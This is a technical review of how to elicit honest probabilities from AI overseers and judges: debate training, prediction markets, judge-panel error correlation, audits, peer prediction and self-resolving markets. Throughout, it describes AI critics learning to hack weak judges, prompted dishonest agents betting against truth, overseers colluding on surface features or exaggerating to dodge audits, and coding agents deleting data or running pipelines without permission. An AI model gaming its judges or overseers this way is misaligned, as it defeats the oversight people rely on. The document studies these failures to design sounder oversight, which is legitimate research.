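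The vote share did affect the critic's incentives. The critic tended to quibble about the wording of problems, for instance whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. A critic that wins two of eight votes earns 0.25, whereas a reward based on the majority verdict would give it nothing. But partial credit can also help a critic that is only starting to find real errors. Both main runs used vote shares, so the improvement came from adding a critic, and the experiment can't show whether graded rewards did better or worse than yes/no ones.

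The critic also had no reason to be honest, because it got a higher reward whenever the judge doubted the solution, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at greater length. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, an estimator that gives a true claim a low probability loses as soon as the prover picks that claim and the judge confirms it.

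Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, saw worse behavior from critics. Their judge chose among three decisions and gave no probability. With a weak judge, the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh language. When it had two turns, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final statement, which the solver couldn't answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. The plotted results came from one random seed, and the problems were easier than those Kenton and colleagues used.

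Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than having none. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that optimizing the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing over optimizing the solver against a fixed critic, though extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool. They selected the best of many sampled arguments instead of changing the model's weights, which could explain the difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain ability level. Their judges gave yes/no verdicts, so the study didn't test calibration.

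Some studies use "debate" to mean models discussing a question together and stating their confidence, with no judge and no opposing interests. Better calibration has had little consistent effect in these studies. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), correcting the models' confidences raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5% in one pairing, but in other cases accuracy was the same or slightly better without the correction. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), models rewarded for correct answers and well-placed confidence stopped responding to each other's reasoning and wrote only a final answer, until the researchers changed the set-up to make them engage.

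### A first test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and split that claim into parts, the estimator gave its probabilities, and the prover chose where to continue. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

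Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a steady trend. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

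Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their data don't establish this. Training barely moved the prover's outputs away from those of the original model, so the experiment can't show what a prover would do once it had learned to exploit the estimator. The models were also small, the debates were shallow, and the stronger model's noisy verdicts were only weakly related to the truth.

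Guan and Hou also changed the estimator's incentive. Their estimator learned from a Brier score on subclaims that the stronger model had labelled, whereas in the original protocol it learns from the prover's bets. Labelling subclaims is possible for questions about a passage, but not for the cases that motivated the protocol, in which nobody can tell which subclaim is false. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

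They suggest training the estimator alone first, on clean subclaims with reliable labels, and adding a prover only once its probabilities are calibrated. A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that a larger model could manage that first stage. Their critic learned to classify finished solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task and it had correct labels, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

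## Combining overseers through averages and prediction markets

A developer who doesn't trust any single overseer can ask several and combine their answers. Many of the mistakes will cancel out if the overseers make different ones. Otherwise, the developer pays for extra overseers without getting a more accurate answer.

### Votes and averages

Suppose three judges read a proof. Two give it a 0.8 chance of being correct. The third gives it 0.01, perhaps because it thinks it has found a counterexample. Three simple rules combine these credences differently:

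| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | two of three are above 0.5 | "correct" |
| Mean of probabilities | (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.01) / 3 | 0.54 |
| Mean of log-odds | (1.39 + 1.39 − 4.60) / 3 = −0.61 | 0.35 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 at $p = 0.5$ and grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The last rule averages the three log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the judges' evidence.

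If the third judge lowered its credence from 0.01 to 0.001, the mean of the probabilities would hardly change, but the combined credence from averaging log-odds would drop from 0.35 to 0.20. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out that averaging log-odds gives low probabilities more influence than averaging probabilities does. This is useful if the third judge has found a counterexample. But a faulty judge that reports exactly 0 would force the combined credence to 0 whatever the others reported, so a user has to keep reports away from 0 and 1.

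The best rule also depends on whether the judges share the same evidence. Suppose half of all proofs are correct and two judges each give a proof a 0.8 probability of being correct, which is odds of 4 to 1. If both noticed the same thing, the combined probability is still 0.8. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94, which no average of 0.8 and 0.8 can produce.

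Forecasters often extremize an average, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1 to move the probability away from 0.5. For two judges, the right factor is 1 when they repeat the same evidence and 2 when their evidence is independent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best use of the forecasters' information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, for a closely related average, that a small move away from 0.5 is more likely to help than to hurt.

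These arguments assume that the individual forecasts are sound, but language models are often overconfident. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that if two judges have independent evidence but both report twice the log-odds it supports, the correct multiplier for their mean log-odds falls from 2 to 1, so the plain mean is exactly right.

### A market that pays for better probabilities

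A developer can also have judges bet. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot that gave models a million units of play money and asked how much they would bet on another model answering correctly, instead of asking for a yes/no prediction. But the size of a bet doesn't always reveal a model's credence. If bets pay even money, a model maximizing its expected wealth should bet everything whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99.

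The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003, avoids this by raising the price as a trader buys. A program sells two kinds of share. One pays 1 if the claim is true, and the other pays 1 if it is false. When traders hold $q_T$ and $q_F$ of these shares, the cost function is

$$C = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_T/b} + e^{q_F/b}\right)$$

and the price of a "true" share is

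$$p = \frac{e^{q_T/b}}{e^{q_T/b} + e^{q_F/b}}$$

A trader pays whatever its purchase adds to $C$. The constant $b$ determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

If $b = 100$ and nobody has traded, the price is 0.5 and $C$ is 69.3. A judge that believes the claim has a 0.7 chance of being true buys 84.7 "true" shares, which moves the price to 0.7 and $C$ to 120.4. The purchase costs 51.1. If the claim is true, the shares pay 84.7, a profit of 33.6. If it is false, the judge loses the 51.1.

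These amounts are $100\ln(0.7/0.5)$ and $100\ln(0.3/0.5)$. In other words, the judge receives 100 times the difference between the logarithmic score of its new price and that of the old one. Because the logarithmic score is proper, the judge does best on average by stopping at its own credence:

| Price after the trade | If true | If false | Expected profit at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
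| 0.6 | +18.2 | −22.3 | +6.1 |
| 0.7 | +33.6 | −51.1 | +8.2 |
| 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 | +5.4 |

The next trader starts from 0.7 and earns money only by improving on it. When the payments are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, so the developer pays only for the improvement from the first price to the last. If the first price is 0.5, the total can never exceed $100\ln 2$, or about 69.3, however many traders take part.

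Under this formula, a trader with enough money moves the price all the way to its own credence, so the final price could be just the last trader's opinion. The market combines opinions only if traders have limited budgets or treat the current price as evidence. Bets also have to be settled against some outcome, and where nobody can check the claim, that outcome may be a judge's later opinion.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a method with only one round. Each model reports a prediction and a wager $w$, and the wagers become the weights in an average of the predictions. The payment is

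$$w\,(s - \bar{s} - c\,w)$$

where $s$ is the model's proper score, $\bar{s}$ is a benchmark that depends only on the other models, such as their average score, and $c$ is a constant. The model can't influence $\bar{s}$, so an honest prediction is always best. If the model expects to beat the benchmark by $A$, its best wager is $A/(2c)$, and if it expects to do worse, it should wager nothing. Weighting models by their stated confidence would reward exaggeration, while this payment makes exaggeration costly. In tests with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the method predicted about as well as centrally trained methods, one of which could read every model's internal activations. But an overconfident model will also overestimate $A$ and get too much weight.

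### Learning from the price

A market needs traders that can work out what others know from how they trade. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with three agents trading under the LMSR. Each market had three yes/no facts, each with a 50% chance of being yes. In three of the four versions, each agent knew a different fact. Together, the agents always knew enough to settle the claim.

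In the easy version, the claim was true if at least two of the three facts were "yes", and all three were. The first agent knows its own fact is "yes", so it should move the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if its fact were "no", so the second agent can infer the first agent's fact from the price. The second agent's own fact is also "yes", so it moves the price to 1.

In the hardest version, each agent knew the other two agents' facts but not its own, and the claim was true if exactly two facts were "yes". All three facts were again "yes". The first agent sees two "yes" facts and should set the price at 0.5. The second should leave it there. Although these two trades look uninformative, the third agent can deduce from them that its own fact is "yes" and the claim is false. If its fact had been "no", the second agent would have seen one "yes" and one "no". The second agent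 would have known from the first agent's trade that its own fact couldn't also be "no", and would have moved the price to 1.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Economic theory predicts that rational traders would reach the right answer at every difficulty level, but the median final price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the hardest. The medium result is less impressive because the last agent to trade knew a fact that settled the claim on its own.

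Averages were much worse than medians because some markets, including over 19% of the hardest ones, ended with nearly all the probability on the wrong answer. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version, they failed about as often, but prices near 0.5 replaced many of the confident errors. An overseer's user would welcome that change, since a price near 0.5 shows that the answer needs more checking.

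Letting the agents post public comments made no significant difference. Traders profit from what others don't know, and these agents usually wrote much less in public than in their private notes. A developer who runs all three agents could more simply give one agent all three facts.

### Why more judges stop helping

Every agent in these markets had something to contribute. But judges that all read the same proof may have nothing to add to each other, and in that case how many judges are useful depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

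Record each judge's result on a question as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the results have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $r$ between any two judges, the average over $N$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr)$$

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

members. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$ and can't go higher:

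| Judges | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.4$ | $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

In a simple model, the same number is the right factor for extremizing. Assume a base rate of 50% and equally good, calibrated judges whose log-odds are normally distributed around a value set by the truth, with correlation $r$. The best combined log-odds are then the mean log-odds times $N_{\text{eff}}$. If ten such judges all report 0.8, the combined odds are about a million to one when $r = 0$ and less than 7 to 1, or 0.87, when $r = 0.7$. (Here $r$ is the correlation between log-odds. Most published studies measure the correlation between right and wrong verdicts, so their figures can't be used directly as a correction.)

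### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured these correlations in LMSR markets. The main traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question, with $b = 100$. Each saw the current price and stated an answer and a confidence. If the confidence was above the price, the agent spent a share of its money equal to the difference. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45 at a price of 0.5, moving the price to about 0.68. Money carried over across 50 questions, so accurate agents gained influence.

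The correlation between honest agents' errors was 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The nine extra agents therefore brought no visible benefit, though the market's margin of error of 5.2 points is too wide to show that trading did harm. Begin and colleagues also give 67.6% for a market with one dishonest agent, so one of these figures may be a mistake. Other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%, which supports the same conclusion. Markets of 5 to 40 agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

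Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to favor the kinds of answers that raters chose. They compared versions of the same model before and after one such method, direct preference optimization (DPO):

| Model | Correlation before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
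| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before DPO, so the Tulu results are more informative. They show a large effect, but a higher correlation between copies doesn't mean each copy has become a worse judge. The 70B model became 10 points more accurate. Copies of one model differ only through random sampling. If a model has a 30% chance of error on every question, its copies' errors are uncorrelated, and a vote among many copies will nearly always be right. If it is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, its error rate is still 30%, but the correlation is 1 and voting doesn't help. DPO makes answers more predictable, which moves a model toward the second case.

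Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found no such rise when they trained three small open models as judges. The average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This doesn't contradict the DPO result, because they used GRPO instead, trained for only 100 steps, and mostly paired different models.

Making the agents' answers more random or the agents more varied reduced the correlation between them. Raising Llama's sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes its answers more random, lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Even at 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to only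 2.2 independent ones.

### Dishonest traders

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with dishonest ones prompted to identify the truth and bet against it. For comparison, they ran a "debate" without a judge, in which the agents read one another's answers and then answered again.

| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
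| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when most agents were honest, probably because they could learn from one another's reasoning. With nine dishonest agents, misleading arguments spread and debate fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The market did better there, and this is the only row where the margins of error clearly don't overlap.

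One reason may be that dishonest agents lose money when they bet on wrong answers, so they have less influence on later questions. Another may be that a small model told to bet against the truth sometimes gets the truth wrong and bets on the right answer by accident. Either way, 59.6% isn't much better than guessing and is about 11 points below one honest agent working alone.

In a further test, the experimenters' software made the dishonest agents skip any trade when the price of the true answer was already above 0.65. With nine dishonest agents, the market's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, because overturning a confident price is expensive. But the agents didn't choose to skip these trades, and a determined adversary with enough money would keep trading. The honest agents were also overconfident, usually stating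 probabilities of 0.9 to 1.0, which made them bet heavily and drove prices up quickly. Begin and colleagues call the result an upper bound for this reason.

The study used only two-option questions, models of at most 70 billion parameters, and adversaries that were dishonest only because they were prompted to be. A strong model that had learned to deceive might be better at choosing when to do it.

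### Panels of different models

Larger models from competing companies also share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

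The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. With independent judges who had the same individual error patterns, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these "errors" are reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was worth only 2.7 judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

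Newer models are more accurate, and their errors may overlap even more. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges about as redundant as a panel of 1.4 independent ones. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised this effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make more of them, so a panel with a higher effective number isn't necessarily more accurate.

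A low average correlation can also hide errors that judges share. In a test with artificially altered labels, Hossain and colleagues concentrated the errors in cases where a group of judges shared a bias toward answers in a particular position. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable.

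Mixing model families seems to work better when judges give scores and the user averages them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models on 2,904 records of coding agents. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorized deletions, and each model rated the severity from 1 to 10. Averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times, because two models may be biased in opposite directions.

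An agent assigned to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline without permission. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2 because the harm was small, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another case, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 3 and GPT-5.5 a 7. Running the same model ten times wouldn't have corrected Sonnet 4.6's leniency in the first case or GPT-5.5's severity in the second.

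Combining models raised the best rank correlation with the reference scores only slightly, from 0.90 for a single model to 0.91 for a pair and 0.92 for a trio. Apollo Research chose and tested these combinations on the same data, so even these gains may be overstated. The savings may matter more, since an average of two cheap models often beat one expensive model. The reference scores also came from language models, so ratings that agree with them aren't necessarily correct, and the ratings measure severity rather than probability.

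Findings differ on how much more correlated judges' errors are when the judges come from the same model family. Apollo Research found error correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between two GPT models, but no such pattern among Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. A developer therefore needs labeled data from its own task to measure how correlated its judges' errors are.

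### Using a few labels well

With some labelled cases, a developer can learn how much to trust each judge. If judges err independently and a judge is right with probability $a$, its "yes" should add a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ to the combined log-odds and its "no" should subtract that weight. The weight is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. The second judge is just as useful as the first, because the formula reverses its votes.

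*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that developers should keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel. In theory this can't hurt, since someone who knew exactly how the judges behave could ignore a useless one. In practice, adding up weights as if the judges were independent makes a large panel far too confident. On JudgeBench, 38 judges combined this way were right 73.9% of the time, but their average logarithmic loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 they would have got by reporting 0.5 every time. The three most accurate judges did better on both measures, with 80.3% accuracy and a loss of 0.50.

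After Li fitted a correction to labelled cases, the order reversed, and the full panel's loss (0.016) was lower than the top five's (0.019). Li recommends the method for anyone with at least 30 labels. But these losses look suspiciously low. Each credence on the wrong side of 0.5 adds a loss of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.016 allows errors in at most 2.3% of cases, and the panel was wrong in 26% before the correction. Rescaling its credences shouldn't remove nearly all of those errors. But if the right answer had the same label in almost every pair, the correction could have learned to predict that label whatever the judges reported. The theoretical argument for keeping weak judges still holds, but these figures add little support for it.

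A developer also has to decide how complicated a rule to fit for combining the verdicts. The most flexible rule is a table that lists, for every combination of verdicts, the share of cases that were good. It can capture patterns such as "trust judge A unless B and C both object". But seven yes/no judges have 128 possible combinations, so 100 labels would leave many rows empty. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules, such as weighted sums, on four datasets, using five different numbers of labels for each. The simpler rules had the lower error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table had the lower error on artificial data in which the right answer depended on six judges' verdicts jointly, once there were enough labels to fill it.

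Hossain and colleagues got a similar result with rules designed to discount correlated judges. They used 100 labelled examples to choose among four rules on each of eight fact-checking datasets, and chose plain majority voting every time.

Without labels, no analysis of the judges' agreement can fully separate quality from a bias they all share. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves this for a simple model in which each judge's score mixes an answer's quality with a superficial feature such as length. The scores look the same statistically if quality and the feature swap roles.

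Their remedy is to vary the superficial feature while keeping the answer's content. A program or a language model rewrites the answer to be longer, shorter or differently formatted, and the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores reveals a bias, and the method gives less weight to the judges and combinations of judges whose scores change most. It had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets, using open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 65.8%, compared with 60.5% for the best earlier method. The rewrites need no labels, though Shin and Sala used some labelled data to choose among rewrites and tune the settings. The method can find only the biases that someone thinks to test, and training may lead a policy to exploit others.

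## Scoring when the outcome is never seen or depends on the report

A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports only if someone eventually learns whether the claim was true and the report doesn't influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the second condition to McCarthy's 1956 paper, which assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could affect the event. AI overseers often work where one or both conditions fail. People may never learn whether a research-level proof is right, and a developer who asks which of two plans is better usually tries only one.

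### Random audits

If checking every claim is too expensive, the developer can check a random sample. Suppose it checks one claim in ten and multiplies the score of each checked claim by ten. If $S(r)$ is the expected score of a report $r$ under full checking, the overseer now expects

$$0.1 \times 10\,S(r) + 0.9 \times 0 = S(r)$$

The report that was best under full checking is therefore still best.

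When every claim has the same chance of a check, the multiplication only restores the size of the average score, and honesty would be optimal without it. It is essential when the chances differ. Suppose the developer checks half of all reports between 0.2 and 0.8, because they look doubtful, and 5% of the rest. Without the correction, an overseer with a credence of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105 if it reports 0.7, but 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 if it reports 0.9. It would learn to report more extreme probabilities to avoid checks. Dividing each loss by the chance of a check restores the losses to 0.21 and 0.25. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same correction to forecasts about actions that a decision-maker may or may not take.

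Dividing each loss by the probability of a check makes the score noisier. If the overseer reports 0.9 for a false claim and that claim is among the 5% randomly checked, the loss counts as 16.2 instead of 0.81.

Audits elicit truthful reports and have no uninformative equilibrium, because each overseer's score depends only on its own report and the facts. But the overseer must not be able to predict which claims the developer will check. If the developer can check only easy claims, the overseer has no incentive to be honest about hard ones.

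A panel of models could replace the human checker. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 prediction-market questions with known outcomes. A confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. When the models discussed the questions first, accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading correct ones. An overseer scored against such a panel would also learn its mistakes. The panel's unanimous, high-confidence answers were right 97.9% of the time, but they covered only 47% of the questions, so people would still have to settle the rest.

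### Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum

If nobody can check any of the claims, the developer can only compare the overseers' reports with one another. Rewarding them for matching doesn't work well. Suppose nine in ten proofs are sound, and two overseers each see a proof as "fine" or "flawed". Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An overseer that sees a flaw should still believe that the proof is sound with probability 0.69, because most proofs are sound. It expects the other overseer to say "fine" with probability 0.62, so it says "fine" to match, despite having seen a flaw.

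Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, solves this by turning each judge's report into a forecast of the other judge's report. If a judge sees "fine", the other will say "fine" with probability 0.78. If it sees "flawed", that probability is 0.62. The developer, who has to know these probabilities, uses the one that matches each judge's report as its forecast and scores it against what the other judge said. A judge that sees a flaw now has an expected Brier loss of 0.237 if it reports the flaw and 0.265 if it says "fine". Each judge minimizes its expected loss by reporting honestly, as long as the other judge does too.

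But the judges can get a lower loss by ignoring the proofs. If both always say "fine", each is scored on a forecast of 0.78 that the other will say "fine". The other always does, so each judge's loss is 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when both are honest. Always saying "fine" is also an equilibrium, because a judge that changed its answer alone would have a higher loss.

The usual fix, which requires many proofs, is to score two judges by how often they agree about the same proof, minus how often one judge's report on one proof matches the other's report on a different proof. Honest judges agree 68% of the time on the same proof and 61.5% on different ones, so they score 0.065. Judges that always say "fine" score 1 − 1 = 0. But suppose both judges secretly report whether the proof is longer than average, and half the proofs are. They always agree on the same proof and agree half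 the time on different ones, so they score 0.5. This method, called peer prediction, rewards whatever the judges can most reliably agree on, so it elicits the truth only when the judges coordinate on the truth. Language models with similar training could easily coordinate on length or style instead.

Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, works even if the developer doesn't know the base rate or the judges' accuracy. Each judge gives an answer and forecasts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of judges who gave it divided by the geometric average of the forecasts for that share. A proper score rewards accurate forecasts. If 40% of judges say "flawed" when the average forecast was 25%, "flawed" scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$ and "fine" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$.

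This scoring rule can reward a correct minority. A judge that has seen a flaw takes this as evidence that others will see it too, so it expects "flawed" to be more common than the average judge predicts. The argument depends on a large group with the same starting beliefs and independent evidence. If every judge says "fine" and predicts that all the others will, each answer scores $\ln 1 = 0$ and the developer learns nothing.

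*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reviews this literature and describes the empirical tests as limited, with mixed results.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's own design works like the logarithmic market scoring rule, but with a later judge's opinion in place of the outcome. Judges report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. If the final judge's credence is $r$, a judge that moved the market from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$ receives

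$$r \ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

A judge that moves the market from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 if the final credence is 0.9 and loses 0.26 if it is 0.3. The last few judges get a flat fee because too few judges follow them to score them fairly.

The successors matter because they weaken two incentives to misreport. If the final judge sees a report and believes it, the reporter gains by exaggerating, since it scores higher when both of them end up near certainty. If the final judge doesn't see the report, the reporter gains by hedging toward the common starting belief. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives weaken as the final judge gains more independent evidence. By their formula, honesty is strictly best with six successors when judges are right 80% of the time, as in the proof example. More detailed evidence would require more successors, because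 it allows smaller lies.

The proof requires the judges' evidence to be independent once the truth is fixed, which is a serious obstacle for language models. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. At that level of error correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than six.

If every judge repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report, so everyone scores zero, which is less than honest judges score on average. In another equilibrium, all the judges swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". In the honest equilibrium, the market elicits the judges' pooled beliefs. If they all share a misconception, the final judge has it too, and the market penalizes anyone who contradicts the misconception.

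A simpler idea is to run an ordinary market and settle it at its own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. In one case it describes, researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected it to settle on the real outcomes, so this result is not evidence that self-settling markets work.

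### Predicting what a judge will come to believe

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI Safety via Market Making*, uses a judge's considered opinion as the outcome. One model, the market maker, predicts the credence the judge will have after hearing further arguments. A second model supplies the arguments and is rewarded for how far they move the prediction. When arguments stop moving the prediction, the judge reads them and states a credence. The market maker is then scored on how well it predicted that credence.

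Suppose a judge starts with a credence of 0.3, a misleading argument would raise it to 0.9, and a rebuttal would then lower it to 0.2. A good market maker predicts 0.2 from the start, so the misleading argument earns no reward. But if the rebuttal is too long for the judge to follow, the accurate prediction is 0.9. The proposal therefore elicits what the judge would be persuaded to believe, which matches the truth only if true arguments eventually win. If the judge ignores arguments, the market maker predicts the judge's first impression, which is uninformative.

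*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on 16 models. One copy of a model answered a question with a probability and its reasoning. A second copy argued for whatever would change the probability most, and the first copy then answered again. This continued until the first copy had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first copy's initial answer, in percentage points.

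| Models | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The paper gives the GPT average on justice as −1.0, but its five individual results average −0.3. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Mid-sized Qwen models gained the most, up to 20 points. The Llama average on TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model's gain of 17 points. GPT-4.1 changed by less than 2.5 points on every dataset, and the two open GPT models usually got worse. Gho and colleagues also report up to 8% higher accuracy than debate.

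These results are weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. The market maker revised its own opinion instead of predicting a separate judge's, and neither model was trained, so the experiment didn't test the incentives. The baseline also had only one attempt, whereas the final answer came after several rounds of thinking. A fairer comparison would let the model reconsider equally often without an opponent. The stopping rule is also loose, because it counts answers of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 as settled even though they cross from "no" to "yes".

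### Paying for corrections

An overseer can also supply information for a person's decision, and the person then has to judge how useful it was. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows how this can reward half-truths. In its example, a person gives an event a probability of 0.1. A first fact raises it to 0.4, and a second fact puts the first in context and lowers it to 0.2. With a logarithmic score, a person who sees only the first fact estimates that it improved their expected score by 0.31, while a person who sees both estimates an improvement of only 0.04. If the person's own estimate sets the reward, the overseer gets a higher reward by leaving out the second fact.

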